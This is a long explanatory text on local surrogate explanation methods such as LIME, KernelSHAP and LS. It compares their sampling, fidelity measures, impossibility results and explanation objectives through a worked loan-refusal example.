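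To compare methods, Laugel and colleagues measured "local fidelity". They drew a small ball around each case, with a radius of 5% of the distance to the farthest point in the dataset, and tested how well the surrogate separated the black box's two classes inside it. The score was the AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random input from one class above a random input from the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the credit-card default data, LIME scored 0.67 on average, LIME with a tuned kernel width scored 0.70, and LS scored 0.85. On three other real datasets, LS beat the better version of LIME by 0.09 to 0.13.

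This is good evidence that tuning the kernel does not make up for sampling in the wrong place, at least for someone who wants to know about the boundary. The choice of AUC as the measure already reflects that aim. AUC needs inputs from both classes, so it cannot score a surrogate in a ball that lies entirely on one side. It also ignores how well the surrogate tracks the predicted probability where the class stays the same. Poyiadzi and colleagues add that the method does not determine how large the ball around the boundary should be, and that one point may not represent a boundary that lies near the case in several directions.

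LORE explores the boundary more widely by running two searches with a genetic algorithm. One looks for inputs that resemble the case and get the same prediction, and the other looks for inputs that resemble it but get a different prediction. LORE measures resemblance by combining straight-line distance for numerical features with simple matching for categorical ones. It then fits a decision tree to the inputs it finds, which gives a rule for the prediction and changes that would lead to another one. Because the neighbourhood has no fixed radius, it is unclear how far from the case the rule applies.

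LEAP and PALEX both use the training data to choose inputs. LEAP first estimates how many independent directions the data near the case vary in. If customers' incomes and debts rise together, for instance, these two features may amount to a single direction. LEAP projects the case onto these directions, samples and weights around it much as LIME would, and converts the samples back into the original features before fitting the surrogate. PALEX keeps a random selection of the case's features and fills in the others from the data. It then gives more weight to an input if the input and the case share combinations of values that are common in the training data. This reduces the influence of unusual combinations of values, for a reason similar to the one for requiring counterfactuals to be plausible.

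**Shares of a total.** KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, takes its aim from game theory. Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members by averaging what each member adds over every order in which they could join. KernelSHAP treats features as the members. For each subset of features, it keeps the case's own values for those features and averages the black box's output over possible values of the rest. It then fits a weighted sum to the record of which features it kept. If it kept $s$ of the $d$ features, the weight is

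$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

With ten features, KernelSHAP gives an input a weight of 0.1 if it keeps one or nine of the case's values, and 0.0014 if it keeps five. The weight is infinite for keeping all or none, which forces the surrogate to match the case's output and the average output exactly. The weights don't depend on distance from the case, so "local" here means only that each input shares some of the case's values.

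KernelSHAP can use two methods to average over the features it does not keep. It can fill them in from any customers, or only from customers who share the values it did keep. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these methods generally give different results unless the features are independent. The theory behind KernelSHAP uses the second method, which takes a lot of computation, and the program approximates it by assuming independence. The choice of method can affect whether a feature appears in the explanation. If the bank ignores postcodes but postcodes predict income, a postcode gets no share of the score under the first method and may get some under the second. KernelSHAP often needs another approximation as well, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features.

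### Three explanations of the same refusal

The bank's formula is a weighted sum, so every difference between the methods' results comes from the inputs they use and how they encode them. Suppose the average customer earns 40, owes 8 and is 40 years old, which gives a score of 0.4. Suppose also that customers in the loan applicant's debt quartile owe 9.5 on average, while the others owe 7.5, and that customers in her age quartile are 28 on average, while the others are 44. Assume that KernelSHAP treats the features as independent.

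| Method | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default settings | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.96 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| LS, relative sizes per £1,000 or year | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.06 |

The KernelSHAP values add up to −1.3, which is her score of −0.9 minus the average of 0.4. The largest number is for income in LIME, age in KernelSHAP and debt in LS. All three results are correct about the formula. LIME compares her quarters with the others, KernelSHAP compares her with the average customer, and LS shows how a small change to each feature would affect the score near the boundary.

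### What recent methods improve

Most new variants of LIME change the sampling, the surrogate or both. The papers introducing them report higher scores, but they define success in different ways.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of sampling at the boundary. It adds a little random noise to the case to get 150 nearby points. An adversarial attack pushes each point just across the boundary, and a second attack pushes the result just back over it. *ABLE* then fits a logistic regression to the 150 pairs, which closely bracket the boundary. Three of the four versions use attacks that need the model's gradients, so only the fourth works on a black box.

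Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 neural networks across six datasets. They measured fidelity by $R^2$ on predicted probabilities, which averaged 0.91 for the best version of ABLE, 0.83 for the black-box version and 0.50 for LIME. But they drew the test inputs for each method from that method's own neighbourhood. In the cubic example, shrinking the radius from 1 to 0.5 raises $R^2$ from 0.70 to 0.99 with the same kind of surrogate. Some of ABLE's lead could therefore come from an easier test. They also measured stability by adding slight noise to the case and checking how much the five most important features overlapped with the original five. The average overlap was between 0.90 and 0.93 for the four versions of ABLE and 0.88 for LIME, a much smaller difference than in fidelity.

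Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tested every method on 50,000 inputs drawn from a ball around each case and distributed according to the kernel, measuring the typical error of the surrogate's predictions. Their method, HF-LIME, takes its training inputs from the same ball and fits a surrogate made of straight pieces joined at bends. Its error was 65% lower than LIME's on average. LEMON, an earlier method that samples the same way but fits an ordinary weighted sum, had an error 47% lower than LIME's, so much of the improvement came from sampling around the case.

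A surrogate can have a low error even when its explanation is uninformative. On a dataset of liver patients with a simple probabilistic classifier, HF-LIME and LEMON both had errors of 0.003 at the widest kernel, far below their errors at narrower ones, most likely because the classifier's output was almost constant over the wider region. If so, a surrogate with all feature coefficients set to zero would have scored nearly as well. This would be visible in $R^2$, which compares the surrogate with a constant prediction.

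*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* changes LIME's surrogate and leaves its sampling largely the same. The method, NDT-LIME, fits an ordinary decision tree, softens its yes-or-no splits into gradual ones, and adjusts them to match the black box more closely. It gives up simplicity to gain fidelity over the same region, whereas ABLE moves the region and keeps the surrogate linear. On California housing prices, $R^2$ on the sampled neighbourhood was 0.30 for a linear surrogate, 0.89 for an ordinary tree and 0.96 for the softened tree. The softened tree had the highest fidelity on seven of eight datasets. The exception was Ames housing prices, where the linear surrogate scored 0.87 and the softened tree 0.71.

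The same tests also measured stability, the similarity between explanations of one case over repeated random samples, and regularity, the similarity between explanations of neighbouring cases. NDT-LIME did not have the highest stability on any dataset, and on images of digits it scored 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the weighted sum. It had the highest regularity on four of the eight datasets. Neither measure depends on whether an explanation is right, so a method that returned the same coefficients for every customer would get a perfect score on both.

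## Why a surrogate cannot be ranked without a stated objective

LIME, KernelSHAP and LS each put a different feature first for the same refused applicant, and all three were correct about the bank's formula. In their paper on explanation objectives, Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that nobody can call one such explanation better than another without first saying what it is for. Their argument has three premises:

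1. Surrogate methods collect different information from the black box, so their explanations answer different questions.
2. The people who design the methods rarely state which question an explanation answers.
3. Nobody can judge which of two answers is better without knowing the question.

They conclude that the explanations are in general incomparable, and that researchers have worked backwards by proposing solutions before defining the problem.

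The differences between samplers are good evidence for the first premise. The second is less secure, because LS is explicitly designed to describe the nearest part of the decision boundary and KernelSHAP has an exact mathematical target. Poyiadzi and colleagues accept both points, but they object that KernelSHAP's formula helps only someone whose need it fits, and that the program's approximations leave it unclear how close the output is to the true Shapley values.

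For one randomly chosen person in the census data, LIME and SHAP gave conflicting explanations of the same random forest's prediction when both were run with default settings. This single case shows that such conflicts can happen, but not how common they are. It also does not show that either explanation was wrong, because the two methods make different comparisons by default.

Ranking surrogates requires a stated objective only when they estimate different things. LIME with 5,000 samples estimates the same coefficients as LIME with 50, but with less noise, so it is better for any purpose. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to statistics, which summarise something complicated in a few numbers. Mean income is useful for predicting tax revenue and median income for describing a typical household, but neither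 is the better statistic in general.

### Eight methods in one formula

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, make the first premise precise. They show that eight popular methods all solve

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\ \ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

Here $x_0$ is the case, $\xi$ is a random change drawn from the distribution $\mathcal Z$, and $\ell$ measures how badly the simple model $g$ matches the black box $f$ on the changed case. This approach is called *local function approximation*. In all eight methods $g$ is a weighted sum, so the methods differ only in the neighbourhood $\mathcal Z$ and the loss $\ell$.

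| Method | How it changes the case | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds normally distributed noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds normally distributed noise | Slopes |
| Vanilla Gradients | Adds noise of vanishing size | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the whole case by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | Multiplies the whole case by a number approaching 1 | Slopes |
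| LIME | Sets random features to zero, favouring cases close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Sets one feature at a time to zero | Changes in output |

The methods that match slopes need the model's gradients, so they don't work on a black box. Different losses can still give the same result, as when C-LIME and SmoothGrad return the same weights with enough samples. For the cubic $x^3-x$ at zero, both give $3\sigma^2-1$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

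The framework leaves out some methods, such as Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. Its version of LIME is simplified and sets features to zero, whereas LIME's default code for tabular data groups each feature's values into quartiles.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues then prove that no explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood. Let

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f,g,x)$$

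where $\ell(f,g,x)$ is the loss at input $x$. This is the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model can achieve over the whole range of inputs. The theorem states that for any explanation $g^*$, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, the case has another neighbourhood in which the maximum loss of $g^*$ is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

The proof is short:

1. Find the input $x_{\text{adv}}$, anywhere in the range, at which $g^*$ has its largest loss.
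2. Let the new neighbourhood be the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$, sampled evenly.
3. This neighbourhood includes $x_{\text{adv}}$, so the maximum loss of $g^*$ in it equals its maximum loss over the whole range.
4. That is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$, because $d(f,\mathcal G)$ is the lowest maximum that any simple model can achieve.

For the cubic with inputs from −3 to 3 and absolute error as the loss, the best straight line over the whole range is $5.75x$, which is off by up to 6.75, so $d(f,\mathcal G)=6.75$. The line fitted within 0.5 of zero has a slope of −0.85 and is off by 26.55 at $x=3$. The theorem is correct about this line, but the proof uses a neighbourhood that extends six times as far from the case as the one the line was meant to describe.

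The theorem therefore does not help choose between two reasonable small neighbourhoods. The same line is off by at most 0.05 within 0.5 of zero and by at most 0.02 within 0.4, so it fits both well. The theorem also rules nothing out when the black box is itself a weighted sum, because then $d(f,\mathcal G)=0$ and one set of weights can be right everywhere.

In their experiments, they trained models on World Health Organization life expectancy data and on HELOC, and explained 100 predictions from each. They tested each explanation by changing the features it ranked highest or lowest, either setting them to zero or adding random noise, and measuring how much the prediction moved. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best with features set to zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best with added noise.

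The choice of test largely determines which explanation does best, as the bank's formula shows. Setting the applicant's age to zero lowers her score by 1.8, setting her income to zero lowers it by 1.5, and setting her debt to zero raises it by 1.0, so a good explanation for this test ranks age first. Adding one unit to a feature moves the score by 0.10 for debt, 0.06 for age and 0.05 for income, so a good explanation for the noise test ranks debt first.

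### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger negative result about the neighbourhood the user cares about, for methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and the model's average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

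The theorem requires that the feature can vary over an interval around the case and that some of the baseline lies outside that interval. It also requires that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this second condition.

Now suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours the model has near the case, for example whether its output rises or falls with income. The user sees only the attributions and may apply any rule to them, including one that involves tossing a coin. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the rule identifies it correctly. Let sensitivity be the same for the second behaviour. Then

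$$\text{specificity}\ \le\ 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Guessing without looking at the attributions already achieves equality, so the attributions add nothing to the guarantee.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the case but get the same attribution. Suppose each model uses only income, the applicant earns 30, and half of the customers have incomes spread evenly from 25 to 35. In that range, model A's score rises by 0.1 for each extra unit of income, and model B's falls by 0.1. Both scores are zero at 30, so both average zero over these customers. Outside the range, each model can take any shape that gives the other half an average score of −2. The overall average is then −1, so by completeness the attribution for income is 0 − (−1) = +1 in both models. A raise of 5 increases the applicant's score by 0.5 under A and lowers it by 0.5 under B. If the user's rule is to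 answer "a raise helps" with probability $p$ when the attribution is +1, the answer is right for A with probability $p$ and for B with probability $1-p$. Adding features that both models ignore does not help the user, because linearity reduces the problem to income alone.

SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem shows that satisfying them does not enable a user to infer what the model does near the case. Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

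The guarantee concerns the worst case, and real models might be kinder than A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random, they prove that under a suitable baseline the sign of the attribution is wrong about the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 examples, with two tasks:

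- **Recourse:** decide whether raising or lowering a feature, by up to 10% of its range, gives the higher output on average.
- **Spurious features:** decide whether small changes to a feature affect the output unusually strongly.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better, but not reliably. On images, no method did much better than chance. The version of LIME tested sampled only near the case being explained and did not bin features into quartiles, so the results do not carry over to LIME's default settings.

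Both tasks concern small changes, whereas SHAP compares the case with the whole baseline. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against using SHAP for such tasks, but they don't show that it is bad at describing how a case differs from the average.

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once someone has defined the task, the user can often skip attribution and query the model directly. To check whether a feature matters within a small range, the user can try random values in that range and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to detect an output change of 1% when ten features may each move by 5%. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect it with a probability above 90% and no false positives. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, but a single feature needs at most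 about a dozen. The loan applicant's question about a raise of 5 needs only one query, which shows that her score at an income of 35 is −0.65, better but still a refusal.

### Fidelity as the judge

Surrogates all imitate the black box, but the one with the highest fidelity can still be a poor explanation. In the cubic example, the radius with the highest fidelity among 1, 2 and 3 gave a slope with the wrong sign at the case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) give a more extreme example in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. If a surrogate has to describe only a single point, a constant equal to the model's output there has perfect fidelity but is worthless as an explanation. They consider a good local fit necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation.

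They also prove that an outside auditor may be unable to check the fit if the auditor sees only a sample of cases, with their predictions and explanations, and cannot query the model elsewhere. To test a surrogate, the auditor needs other cases from the region it describes. If the region contains one customer in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain nobody else from it. With many features, regions are often far smaller.

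Fidelity itself has more than one definition, and how methods rank could depend on which is used. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) compares two. The usual definition measures how well a real customer's surrogate matches the model on invented cases around her. The "mirrored" definition measures how well surrogates fitted at points around her match the model on the customer herself. Li and colleagues argue that the mirrored definition is better for understanding how the model treats realistic cases, because invented cases made with random noise ignore the links between features.

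Ranking surrogates also requires deciding whether they should be faithful to the model or to the outcomes it predicts. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a weighted sum to its outputs. The weighted sum had an $R^2$ of 0.92 against the network's outputs but 0.67 against the actual costs. On the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, and a weighted sum trained directly on them scored 0.78. The surrogate had missed the part of the network's behaviour that made the network more accurate than a simple model. These were global surrogates, fitted across the whole dataset, so the figures do not apply directly to local ones. The surrogate's lower accuracy on actual costs matters to a researcher who wants to learn what drives those costs, but much less to a customer contesting a quote, who needs to know what the network did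 even if the network was wrong.

An explanation can match the model exactly and still mislead about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model subtracts the effect of age to isolate the part that indicates disease. Age therefore has a nonzero weight in the model, although it is unrelated to the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations can all give it importance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) treats such cases as a counterexample to the common assumption that an explanation faithful to the model is correct.

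Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome. This suits a scientist looking for risk factors, but not an engineer who wants to know what will happen if the hospital records ages wrongly. If the model gives age a weight, those errors will change its predictions, so the engineer needs to see that weight even when age is not associated with the outcome.

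A more correct explanation does not always improve people's understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct by a known standard, in an artificial task where prior knowledge did not help. Fewer people predicted accurately when the explanations were less correct, but not every drop in correctness made a difference. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance.

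### Axioms

Shapley values have a different defence, which is that they are the only way to divide a total that satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. Someone can accept the axioms without accepting a particular set of Shapley values, because the axioms do not determine which total to divide. That depends on what Sarpong and Commey call the *value function*, which defines the model's output when only some of the features are present. KernelSHAP's two ways of filling in the absent features give two such functions, and using a fixed reference case gives a third.

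Compared with the average customer, the loan applicant's Shapley values were −0.5 for income, −0.2 for debt and −0.6 for age. If she instead wants to know how she differs from a typical approved customer, who earns 50, owes 10 and is 40 years old, the values become −1.0 for income, 0 for debt and −0.6 for age. Both sets satisfy every Shapley axiom, even though income has replaced age as the largest in magnitude and debt no longer contributes.

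Sarpong and Commey still value axioms for turning an argument about which explanation is correct into an explicit modelling choice. Haufe and colleagues consider axioms useful sanity checks, but say they don't specify what makes an explanation correct for a given purpose. The impossibility theorem supports Haufe and colleagues' view, since completeness and linearity are axioms, and methods that satisfy both can still fail to show whether a raise would help.

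### Recovering a known model

Han and colleagues propose a test called *model recovery*, which seems to favour no particular user. If the black box is as simple as the surrogate, the explanation should reproduce the black box. For a weighted sum of continuous features, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients pass because they return the weights. The other five methods fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three for continuous data and methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP for yes-or-no data.

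The test can catch real faults. Suppose a model's output is $\sin(wx)$ and $wx=\pi$ for the case being explained. The output is zero both there and at $x=0$, so a method that only switches the feature between its actual value and zero will never detect that the model depends on it.

But the test favors methods that return weights, and the five methods fail it only because they return contributions instead. For the loan applicant, they would return 1.5 for income, −1.0 for debt and 1.8 for age. These numbers correctly show how much each feature contributes to her score, and dividing them by her feature values recovers the weights. Han and colleagues themselves note that a small change to how the loss treats $g$ would let Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input pass.

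Passing the test also does not settle the main choice, which is the neighbourhood. C-LIME recovers a weighted sum at any noise level, so the test cannot be used to choose a level when the model is curved. For the cubic, C-LIME gives a slope of −0.25 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and +2 when it has a standard deviation of 1. Han and colleagues agree that, among methods that pass, the user still has to decide which neighbourhood suits the context.

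### Agreement between methods

People often run several methods and look for agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about the top features, their order and their signs. Almost all thought the numbers themselves were not comparable across methods.

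Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only the shared features that have the same position in both explanations, *sign agreement* counts only those with the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* counts only those with both the same position and the same sign. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. For the loan applicant, LIME ranks income first and age second, while KernelSHAP ranks age first and income second, and both methods give both features negative signs. For these top two features, feature agreement and sign agreement are 1, but rank agreement is 0.

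"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" applied six explanation methods to models trained on tables, text and images. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Feature agreement, the fraction of top features that two methods share, was higher than most of the other measures, but this means little because any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

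In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies chose which explanation to rely on when two disagreed. They picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time and Gradient × Input 7% of the time. Common reasons were that one method had a better theory or was newer, that one explanation matched their intuition, or that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data. Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 people who said they had met such disagreements at work (86%) described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving them. The small sample makes this percentage less reliable.

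Agreement between explanation methods does not show that they give users what they need, because two methods can agree by making similar comparisons. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed strongly on COMPAS, which is unsurprising because the first gives the slope at the case and the second gives the average slope nearby. Their agreement is not independent evidence that the user needs slopes. Developers can also increase agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. This changes the model, but a user who needs to know about recourse still has to check whether any of the agreeing explanations address it.

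### Whether the objective must come first

Few explainability researchers state an objective. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and only 11% gave any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. These percentages are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks. Moshkovitz and colleagues single out LIME's neighbourhood as a setting whose meaning nobody has specified. They consider counterfactual explanations a better example because these have an explicit and testable goal, which is to find the smallest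 change that alters a prediction.

Haufe and colleagues make the same complaint about LIME, arguing that importance has come to be defined as whatever the algorithm outputs. They want researchers to define a problem formally, derive what a correct answer would be, and test methods on artificial data where that answer is known. They expect different uses to need different definitions of correctness.

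*Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) proposes a single target for all explanation methods, "reality itself", instead of a separate definition of correctness for each use. It argues that reaching this target requires causal assumptions. The target is too narrow if reality means the world the model was trained to predict. In the newsgroup example, the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but the developer needed to know that the classifier relied on it. If reality includes the model's workings, the target covers both facts, and the user still has to choose between them. The paper sorts explanation methods by whether they address questions about the data, the model or a decision, which is already a choice of objective.

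A more practical objection is that useful methods often come before theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the example of deep learning, where researchers found good designs by trial and error long before anyone could explain why they worked. They reply that predictive accuracy gave deep learning researchers a clear measure of progress, and that explanation research has no equivalent. Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners gives the objection some support, though. About three-quarters said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, although 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

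A surrogate can be useful for exploration without a formal objective. A developer who sees "Posting" in a LIME explanation can count how often the word appears in each class of the training data, and any imbalance is useful to know about, whatever LIME's neighbourhood was meant to represent. But to learn whether LIME or KernelSHAP is better for finding such faults, the developer has to plant some known faults, or confirm suspected ones, and count how many each method reveals. That count measures success at a stated task, and the ranking could change if the task were instead to help a refused applicant.

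## Stating an explanation objective

"Help the refused applicant" is a need, but nobody can test an explanation against it. To turn it into an explanation objective, someone has to settle six things:

1. who is asking
2. what they want to know
3. which output of the model the question is about
4. which changed inputs count
5. what form the answer should take
6. how to measure the error in the answer

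*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) covers much of this in a longer checklist for describing explanation methods. The checklist includes the audience, purpose, target (data, model or single prediction), scope and medium, such as numbers, plots or text. A developer can fill it in for an existing method or use it to plan a new one. Sokol and Flach also advise stating whether an entry describes the algorithm in theory or its code. Doing so might have prevented the confusion over where LIME takes its samples.

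For a surrogate, the fourth item is the neighbourhood.

### One refusal, three objectives

Suppose the loan applicant can raise her income by up to 10 and pay off up to 10 of debt, and that a regulator treats age as a protected trait. The applicant, the regulator and the bank's developer all have questions about the same model.

| | Applicant | Regulator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can I change to get the loan? | Does age alone alter decisions? | For which customers is the model wrong? |
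| Output | The decision on her application | Decisions on many applications | The gap between predicted and actual repayment |
| Neighbourhood | Incomes of 30 to 40 and debts of 0 to 10, at age 30 | Each applicant at every adult age, with all else fixed | Real past customers whose repayment is known |
| Form | A target income and debt | The share of decisions that change | A short rule that picks out a group |
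| Method | A search of her reachable set | Direct queries to the model | A small decision tree fitted to the model's errors |
| Test | Does the model approve the target, and can she reach it? | How uncertain is the share, given the sample size? | Is the error rate as high among customers not used to find the rule? |

For the applicant, the answer is an income of 40 and a debt of 6, the nearest approved case within her reach. The regulator learns from one query that the bank would have approved the same woman at age 45, but needs a sample of applicants to judge the model as a whole. If changing only the age of 300 randomly chosen applicants changes no decisions, the regulator can be 95% confident that age alone alters fewer than 1% of decisions.

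That test detects only direct use of age. If the bank replaced age with length of credit history, every decision would pass, even though older people tend to have longer histories. A regulator who cares about such proxies needs a neighbourhood in which credit history changes with age, and building one requires a causal model.

The developer cannot use invented customers, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The bank also has no repayment records for people it refused, so it may have to approve a few applicants like this one at random to find out whether it is wrong about them.

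One surrogate cannot serve all three people. A surrogate fitted in the applicant's neighbourhood comes out the same whether or not the bank uses age, because age never varies there. In the regulator's neighbourhood, income and debt stay fixed for each applicant, so comparing the versions of one applicant does not show what she could change. A surrogate of the model's predictions cannot answer the developer's question in any neighbourhood, because it would be the same even if every refused applicant had gone on to repay a loan elsewhere.

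An analyst might hope to cover the first two objectives by varying everything at once. Whether this works depends on how complicated the surrogate may be. In their paper on complexity, fidelity and coverage, Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest several forms that an objective can take. One is to fix the coverage and find the most accurate linear model with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients. With squared error as the measure, this becomes

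$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \mathbb E_{x'\sim\mathcal Z}\bigl[(f(x')-w\cdot x'-b)^2\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert_0\le k$$

where $\mathcal Z$ is the neighbourhood and $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of features with a non-zero weight.

Suppose the analyst can see the bank's scores and sets $k=1$. Over the 121 cases in the applicant's reachable set, the best single feature is debt, with an $R^2$ of 0.80. If the analyst also varies age from 20 to 60, the best single feature is age, again with an $R^2$ of 0.80. The two surrogates are equally faithful to the model on their own neighbourhoods, but the second is useless to the applicant.

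With $k=3$, the surrogate recovers the bank's formula, which answers both the applicant's question and the regulator's. This works only because the formula is a weighted sum. A surrogate that matched a complicated model over all these inputs would usually have to be complicated too.

The other forms that Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest leave more for the user to explore. In one, the user sets a minimum accuracy and examines how complexity changes with coverage. In another, the user sets $k$ and examines how accuracy changes with coverage.

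### Building a surrogate from chosen parts

There may be no ready-made method for a given objective. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy* (short for "build LIME yourself"), divide surrogate methods into three parts that a developer can choose separately:

- **Representation** is how the surrogate describes an input, for example by the original numbers, by bands of values, or by which words are present.
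- **Sampling** produces the changed inputs.
- **Explanation generation** covers the choice of simple model, the weights on the inputs and any limit on the number of features.

The choices affect one another. For example, Sokol and colleagues attribute some of the random variation in LIME's explanations of the same case to how it samples, choosing bands first and then drawing values within them. A developer can avoid this by sampling actual values first and then sorting them into bands. But the samples then have to be close to the case and still include inputs with different predictions, or the surrogate has nothing to learn from.

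The type of simple model also limits which questions a developer can answer with the surrogate. A linear model gives weights, which are comparable only if the features share a scale and are reasonably independent, while a decision tree gives conditions. For the loan applicant, a developer could keep the original features, sample from her reachable set and fit a small tree to the approvals and refusals. The tree might return a rule such as "income of at least 38 and debt of at most 5", which is correct for every case she can reach. LIME's default settings could not produce this rule, because they record only whether her income falls in the same quartile as her original income.

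Sokol and colleagues also criticise the experiments in which Laugel and colleagues found that LS beat LIME. Laugel and colleagues ran LIME with discretisation turned off, so their results may not apply to the default version. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey that sorts LIME's variants by the step they change, lists two other modular tools that let users switch between samplers.

A modular toolkit makes it easier to meet an objective but does not supply one. Sokol and colleagues planned to measure how well a surrogate matches the nearest decision boundary and the model's local and global behaviour. They hoped these measures would reduce the need for user studies, which they think lack an agreed objective and are prone to confirmation bias. However, no measure of fidelity can show whether a person has misread a faithful explanation.

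### What people ask and how they use the answers

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, started from questions instead of methods and built a "question bank" with nine categories, including why the model made a prediction, why it did not make another, what would happen if an input changed, and how to get a different result. They matched six to methods that could answer them. The other three cover the training data, the system's output and its performance. Feature attributions mainly answer "why", while counterfactuals mainly answer "how to get a different result".

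They then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what users of their products wanted to know, and collected 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the bank. For every product, users asked why the system had given a particular output. They usually asked when the output surprised them, so they wanted to know why the system had not given the one they expected. One practitioner complained that LIME might attribute a poor sales forecast to a garment's boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would have done better.

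Counterfactual questions ranked low, and only three came up in the interviews. This is weak evidence about what refused applicants would ask, because the products mostly supported professionals such as doctors and analysts, and Liao and colleagues interviewed designers, not users. They also point out that people may not ask for a kind of explanation they have never seen. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) built on this work with a procedure in which users' questions determine the choice of method, the design and the evaluation. They demonstrated it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

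In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) ran a test close to the developer's objective. They built common problems into a version of the census data and asked 11 data scientists questions designed to reveal six such problems. Each participant used either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and is simple enough to plot. On average, the participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age, but only four of the 11 participants raised any concern. One noticed the jump, could not explain it, and decided it made sense because the plot showed it clearly.

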